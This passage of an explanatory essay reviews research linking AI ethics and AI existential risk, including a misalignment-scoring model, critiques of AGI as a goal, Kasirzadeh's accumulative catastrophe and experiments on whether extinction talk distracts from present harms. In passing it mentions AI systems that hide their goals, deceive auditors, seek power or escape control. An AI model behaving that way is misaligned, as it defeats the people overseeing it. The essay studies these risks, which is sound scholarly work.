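The model is attractive for AI ethics because it does not treat "human values" as a single set, so anyone who uses it has to say whose goals they are counting. For AI safety, it treats alignment as a matter of degree and allows many AI systems to interact with many people, whereas much earlier work considered one system at a time. Kierans and colleagues also connect the model to existential risk, suggesting that researchers could use it to analyse conflicts that AI makes worse.

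But the model cannot measure danger, because it ignores power. The last row of the table could describe 999 people and one AI system whose goal is incompatible with all of theirs. The score is 0.002, or almost perfect alignment, even if the AI could kill everybody. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a user could give some agents extra influence, but they advise against it because they want the model to help align AI more fairly. Their choice is reasonable for judging whose interests a system serves but poor for judging whether it could take over.

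Counting everyone equally doesn't always favour the weak either. If 10 people in a population of 1,000 need something that the other 990 oppose, the score is only 0.02.

An agent that gives an area zero weight counts as having no goal there, so it also counts as having no conflict with anyone else in that area. A common fear in AI safety is that a machine will destroy people because it is indifferent to them. Such a machine would score as perfectly aligned in the area of human survival. An analyst would have to find the conflict in another area, perhaps who gets to use the world's energy.

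Averaging can also hide the worst outcomes. The second case study, in which a self-driving car meets an unexpected pedestrian, covers eight problem areas, from hitting the pedestrian to keeping an appropriate speed. With the paper's weights, an even mix of cars and pedestrians in total conflict over all eight areas scores only about 0.11. The same mix would score about 0.35 on hitting a pedestrian alone, but averaging in the other seven areas lowers the score.

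The model also assumes that everyone's goals are known, and the paper leaves open how anyone would learn them. Finding out what an AI system is really pursuing is one of the hardest problems in AI safety, particularly if the system has reasons to hide it. The model describes one moment at a time and doesn't cover whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly for that agent. It is best seen as a way to describe disagreement, and others would still have to work out what the disagreement could lead to.

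### Against AGI as the goal

Dori-Hacohen is also one of sixteen co-authors of *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. Her co-authors include Ghosh and Hazan, who worked on the misalignment model, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who had also complained to Reuters about the pause letter.

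They mainly object that people use the term "AGI" as if its meaning were agreed. OpenAI publicly defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But the paper cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to consider AGI achieved when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet either definition without meeting the other.

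Vague goals also lead to bad science, because it is hard to say what result would count against them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and whether its performance surprises people. They argue that developers rely on generality to put off deciding what a system is for, and compare this to a debt that grows the longer it goes unpaid.

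The other complaints are about how the field picks its goals. Definitions of intelligence involve judgements about which abilities are worth having, even when researchers present the definitions as purely technical. Funding, luck and the available hardware can make a goal popular even without good reasons to pursue it. AGI research needs such expensive computing power that a few companies dominate the research, leaving little influence for experts in other disciplines or for the communities that AI affects.

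In the paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also sceptical of ARC, a series of reasoning tests meant to track progress towards AGI, because they think publicity turns it into one more score to chase. They count ARC among the efforts to make AI research less uniform but doubt that this benefit outweighs the harm.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals by many routes, and give more disciplines and communities a say in choosing those goals. One objection is that the field could keep AGI as its goal and define it better. They admit they can't rule this out, but reply that AGI appeals to people largely as a single unifying vision, which is at odds with having many goals, and that the word now carries too much hype for careful definitions to fix.

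If the field insists on one overarching goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". They would prefer not to have a single goal, and they want democratic deliberation to settle what counts as a benefit. But their suggestion is at least as vague and contested as AGI, so by their own standard it is a weak substitute.

### Does this fit with signing the extinction statement?

I think it does, though somewhat awkwardly. Someone who believes AI could cause human extinction has a strong reason not to want a whole field racing to build AGI. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a different reason. Their main argument doesn't discuss extinction, and a footnote cites the 2022 paper only for the effect of large-scale AI on the climate.

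Dori-Hacohen and her co-authors also warn that interested parties project "utopian or dystopian characteristics onto AGI" to support their demands for power and resources. She signed the extinction statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who seem to be the sort of people this warning is about.

Someone who accepts her 2022 argument can take extinction seriously and still think AGI is a bad concept to build a field around. Some tension remains, because unaligned AGI is the largest of the 2022 paper's dangers by Ord's estimates, and it is hard to say how likely AGI is to kill everyone if nobody can say what it is. Still, a danger can be real without a neat definition. The sixteen-author paper is also weak evidence of what any one of its authors thinks, so it would be a mistake to read it as a change of mind.

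### Has she asked the two fields to cooperate?

There doesn't seem to be a published talk or interview in which Dori-Hacohen directly asks AI ethics and AI safety researchers to work together. The closest she comes in her own words is in her first-person UConn profile, *Shiri Dori-Hacohen*, where she writes that her lab works from "an AI ethics, fairness & safety perspective". Her co-authored papers go a little further. Kierans and colleagues hope to encourage interdisciplinary collaboration on alignment, and warn safety researchers against looking for purely technical fixes. The AGI paper calls for researchers to break down the barriers between disciplines, but it doesn't single out these two fields.

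A National Science Foundation programme on fairness in AI, run with Amazon, helped to pay for both the misalignment model and the AGI paper, so money for an ethics topic supported research on a question from AI safety. Her student Kierans founded a group at UConn called Beneficial and Ethical AI, which runs fellowships in AI safety, although its name refers to ethics. *Artificial Intelligence poses novel social threats, researchers prepare for the worst* (2024), an article in UConn's student newspaper, The Daily Campus, describes Dori-Hacohen's research but quotes only Kierans. He said that people might in theory make biological weapons "in their garage", but that misinformation was the most likely danger.

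## How was the case for joining the two fields received, and does it hold?

Journalists who covered the pause letter in 2023 tended to place Dori-Hacohen on one side of the divide between AI ethics and existential risk, which her 2022 paper had tried to bridge. Reuters opened its story with four experts, including Dori-Hacohen, who were unhappy that the letter cited their work. The other three were Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. Mitchell said that ignoring harms happening now was a privilege some people don't have. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* repeated her remark and added that Dori-Hacohen "had similarly harsh words".

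The words that followed weren't very harsh, and they made a different point. Mitchell, Gebru, Bender and a fourth co-author had published a reply to the letter that complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" and treated the letter's powerful digital minds as imaginary. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* put "fearmongering" in its headline. Dori-Hacohen did not write that reply, and her objection, that the danger doesn't begin with human-level AI, only makes sense if existential risk is worth worrying about. She signed the extinction statement two months later, which would have surprised someone who knew her only from these stories.

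Someone commissioned a short summary of the 2022 paper for two online forums popular with people who worry about existential risk. The summary covered the main causal links but left out the paper's admission that it had not weighed AI's benefits, as well as its offer of a bridge to AI ethics. The few people who replied hardly discussed the argument, and none asked how much risk the links would add. One said the post's title had led them to expect a case that extinction could come extremely soon, and the poster changed the title. Another worried about AI trained on propaganda and proposed an international, colour-coded ranking of sources.

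Scholars have mostly cited the paper in passing. No published work seems to test its causal links or criticise them in detail, so the closest thing to a scholarly discussion is another researcher's similar argument.

### Kasirzadeh's gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), later published in *Philosophical Studies*, contrasts two ways AI could end civilisation. In the "decisive" version, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, as in the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In the "accumulative" version, smaller disruptions from AI build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

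Her example is set in 2040. AI propaganda has wrecked public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order, and governments cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

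Like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, Kasirzadeh starts from harms that AI ethics researchers already study, and her argument does not need a superintelligence. But most of the arrows in the 2022 diagram lead to dangers that exist without AI, such as nuclear war, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss the arrows more or less one at a time. Kasirzadeh also describes how the harms interact, and in her version the interaction itself can cause the collapse.

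An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose five systems, such as the power grid, financial markets and public trust, each have a 10% chance of failing in a given decade, and civilisation can survive any two failures but not three. If the failures are independent, the chance of three or more is about 0.9%. If AI doubled each system's chance of failing to 20%, the chance of three or more would rise to about 5.8%, nearly seven times as high. Researchers who each studied one system would see only a doubling. In Kasirzadeh's account, one failure also makes others more likely, which would raise the chance of three or more further.

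The example simply assumes that there is a threshold and that nobody recovers after crossing it, which are the assumptions that most need evidence. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors would never rebuild.

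She also responds to the objection that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful by arguing that the complexity is an advantage, because it calls for detailed monitoring. That argument is less convincing while nobody knows which thresholds to monitor. Almost any social problem could be counted as contributing to the build-up, so it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. She sees no inherent reason to think the hypothesis less plausible than the decisive version, but she doesn't estimate the probability of either. Her scenario also includes AI that handles its own maintenance and optimisation, which goes well beyond the news feeds and face recognition discussed in the 2022 paper.

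Kasirzadeh cites that paper once, in a list of four works by scholars who do not necessarily hold the decisive view, and does not discuss its argument. Her paper supports the same general idea but does not test Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's version of it.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

An ethics researcher can agree that AI weakens society and still refuse to talk about extinction. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, quote the law professor Ryan Calo's response to the extinction statement. Calo wrote that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating inequality, degrading information and exploiting natural resources. His view is close to the 2022 argument, but he concluded that people should focus on privacy, bias and social and environmental effects because these problems are actually happening.

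In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain why it might be necessary to choose between the two fields' concerns. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and researchers and funders have limited time and money, so making extinction a global priority leaves less for everything else. Remedies can also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might help to prevent a rogue system, but it could also make models harder to inspect and monopolies harder to break. Richards and colleagues accept that some research on extinction is worthwhile, but they object to ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

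Critics also suspect that the warnings serve powerful companies. *AI and the falling sky* (2024), in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, describes conflicts of interest when technology leaders dominate public debate about ethics, but concludes that people should take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check an executive's claims, but it doesn't make them false. Not all technology executives promote the warnings, either. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, co-wrote the essay against making extinction a priority.

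Sætra and Danaher answer the scarcity argument with ordinary risk management. Competent managers at a chemical company work to prevent spills this year and also prepare for changes that could destroy the business in twenty years, in proportion to the likelihood and size of each risk. They can also acknowledge a risk and decide to tolerate it for now. Ethics researchers could use this framework to argue that existential risk researchers overrate the risk of extinction, and the two sides would at least be disagreeing about the same thing.

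But some critics think the framework concedes too much. Bender has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Gebru has linked the first group's ideas to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher doubt that such critics would try to agree on a chart of risks, since choosing which risks to include is already a political act.

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives a blunter reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he proposes this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could end the species. Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning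 to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes any probability matter. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Price is right that a small chance of extinction deserves attention, but his principle gives ethics researchers little reassurance about funding. If risks are judged by the size of the possible disaster, preventing extinction will almost always be funded ahead of fixing biased hiring software. He does recommend a joined-up approach, partly because separate specialists might use scarce resources inefficiently. Whether combining their work would be more efficient depends on how much of it overlaps.

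### An experiment on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction talk makes people care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants saw five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

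Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines worked as intended, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effects on ratings of present harms were mixed:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
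|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-values account for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The only sign of distraction is the drop in perceived impact in the second experiment, but its p-value is just above 0.05 and the drop did not reappear in the larger third experiment. People in the third experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

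This is decent evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people forget about bias and misinformation, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent drop in concern, so a small drop is still possible. Participants also saw only a few headlines once, whereas real coverage goes on for years. And people can rate every problem as worrying, but a limited budget requires choosing between them.

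Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The critics' strongest arguments are about these effects.

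Häggström cites evidence other than opinion surveys, namely the growth in attention to AI ethics during 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considers political attention and finds the distraction claim largely unsupported. But growth doesn't rule out distraction, because ethics funding might have grown more without the talk of extinction.

### Would a broader field neglect loss of control?

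Safety researchers have the opposite worry. If "AI safety" comes to include bias, misinformation and carbon emissions, loss of control becomes one item on a long list, and anyone who accepts Ord's estimates will think it deserves far more than an equal share. The work also requires different expertise. Knowing how rumours spread on social media doesn't help much in finding out whether a model is hiding its goals.

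Kasirzadeh's proposals partly support this objection. She thinks decisive risks call for centralised control, similar to the rules against nuclear proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they learn. She sensibly suggests running both together, but a government that built only the network would do little about a rogue superintelligence.

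One reply is that the field should never have defined itself by catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp disciplinary line between catastrophic risks and other risks. Even if that is right, a definition doesn't settle how to divide the funding. Kasirzadeh replies more convincingly that methods can move between the fields. Researchers built interpretable models to deal with social risks such as unfair decisions, and safety researchers now study the internal workings of much larger models, hoping to catch dangerous behaviour. Separating the fields would make such borrowing harder.

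Safety advocates may also need the public's help. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, while people become more concerned when they hear about how AI affects jobs, relationships and mental health. So a campaigner who cares only about extinction might still want to work with people who study nearer harms. Ethics researchers could reasonably feel used, particularly if the resulting laws dealt only with extinction.

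### What cooperation has produced

In November 2023, a two-day workshop at Stanford brought together AI safety and AI ethics researchers. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises the talks, including one by Dori-Hacohen. Mark Riedl also spoke. According to Sætra and Danaher, he had criticised the focus on existential threats for implying that other harms don't matter. At least one critic of that focus was therefore willing to work with safety researchers.

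Dori-Hacohen presented a framework for scoring how well any two entities are aligned, from large molecules to the whole biosphere. As in the misalignment model, she rejected the idea of a single set of human needs. She also noted that misalignment arises on platforms where AI plays little or no part, such as WhatsApp. This is a good point about social systems, but it is a problem for the 2022 argument. If falsehoods spread well without a recommendation algorithm, AI is responsible for less of the damage, and fixing the algorithm would prevent less of it.

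Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, made the workshop's most interesting argument connecting the two fields. He and Simon Zhuang had proved a result about an AI system that optimises only some of the things its user cares about. Under certain assumptions, the system eventually makes the user arbitrarily worse off, because it keeps improving what it measures by sacrificing what it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the same mathematics applies when the things measured and left out matter to different people. People whom the designers leave out would then miss the benefits and also be made worse off, because the system would take from them to benefit others.

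An argument that safety researchers use to explain why a misspecified goal is dangerous also explains why excluding people is dangerous. It doesn't show, or need to show, that present harms lead to extinction. It assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another, and some of the audience thought the conclusion might fail without that assumption.

Other speakers presented projects they had already carried out. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. In this case, a technique for controlling a model's behaviour also helped with an ethics problem. But Anthropic still ran the process, and participants noticed that keeping only the rules that enough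 people agreed on could favour majority views.

Since then, the idea of gradual catastrophe has entered general surveys of AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates "decisive" from "accumulative" systemic risks, and lists the erosion of knowledge, concentrated power and mass unemployment under the second. It also covers deception and power-seeking by AI systems. This shows that Kasirzadeh's vocabulary has caught on, but covering two subjects in one overview is much easier than getting two groups of researchers to run a project together. Cooperation has so far produced mostly shared concepts and a few training methods, and it is hard to name a present harm or an existential risk that these have clearly reduced.

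### Shared causes, remedies and priorities

The 2022 paper argues that present harms and existential risks share some causes. Even if they do, the same measures would not necessarily reduce both. The table gives rough judgements about measures that people in either field might support.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Stop optimising news feeds for engagement | Could reduce misinformation and polarisation | Little direct effect |
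| Test health-care software for bias | Could reduce discrimination | Little direct effect |
| Monitor the largest AI training projects internationally | Little effect on systems already in use | Could reveal a dangerous project in time |
| Restrict the open release of powerful models | Could reduce misuse, but also transparency and competition | Could stop dangerous models from spreading |
| Give independent auditors access to models | Could expose bias and privacy failures | Could expose deception, if auditors look for it |

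Only auditing clearly offers something to both fields without setting them against each other, though an auditor who is good at finding racial bias may not know how to test for deception. The case for cooperation is strong for measures like auditing but weak for work on the news feed, which a safety researcher could reasonably leave to someone else even after accepting the whole causal argument.

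Agreeing on priorities is even harder. Kasirzadeh wants "equal attention" for decisive and accumulative risks, but showing that both exist doesn't show that they deserve equal effort. That depends on how likely each is and how much the available work would help. It also depends on how people weigh harm to someone from an algorithm today against the possible loss of every future generation, which evidence about causes won't settle.

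Sætra and Danaher suggest that the two sides could work together on policies they both support, despite their disagreements, while politicians are willing to act. They mention algorithm audits and bans on military AI as areas where even the fiercest critics of extinction talk might join in, though they admit the chance is perhaps slim.
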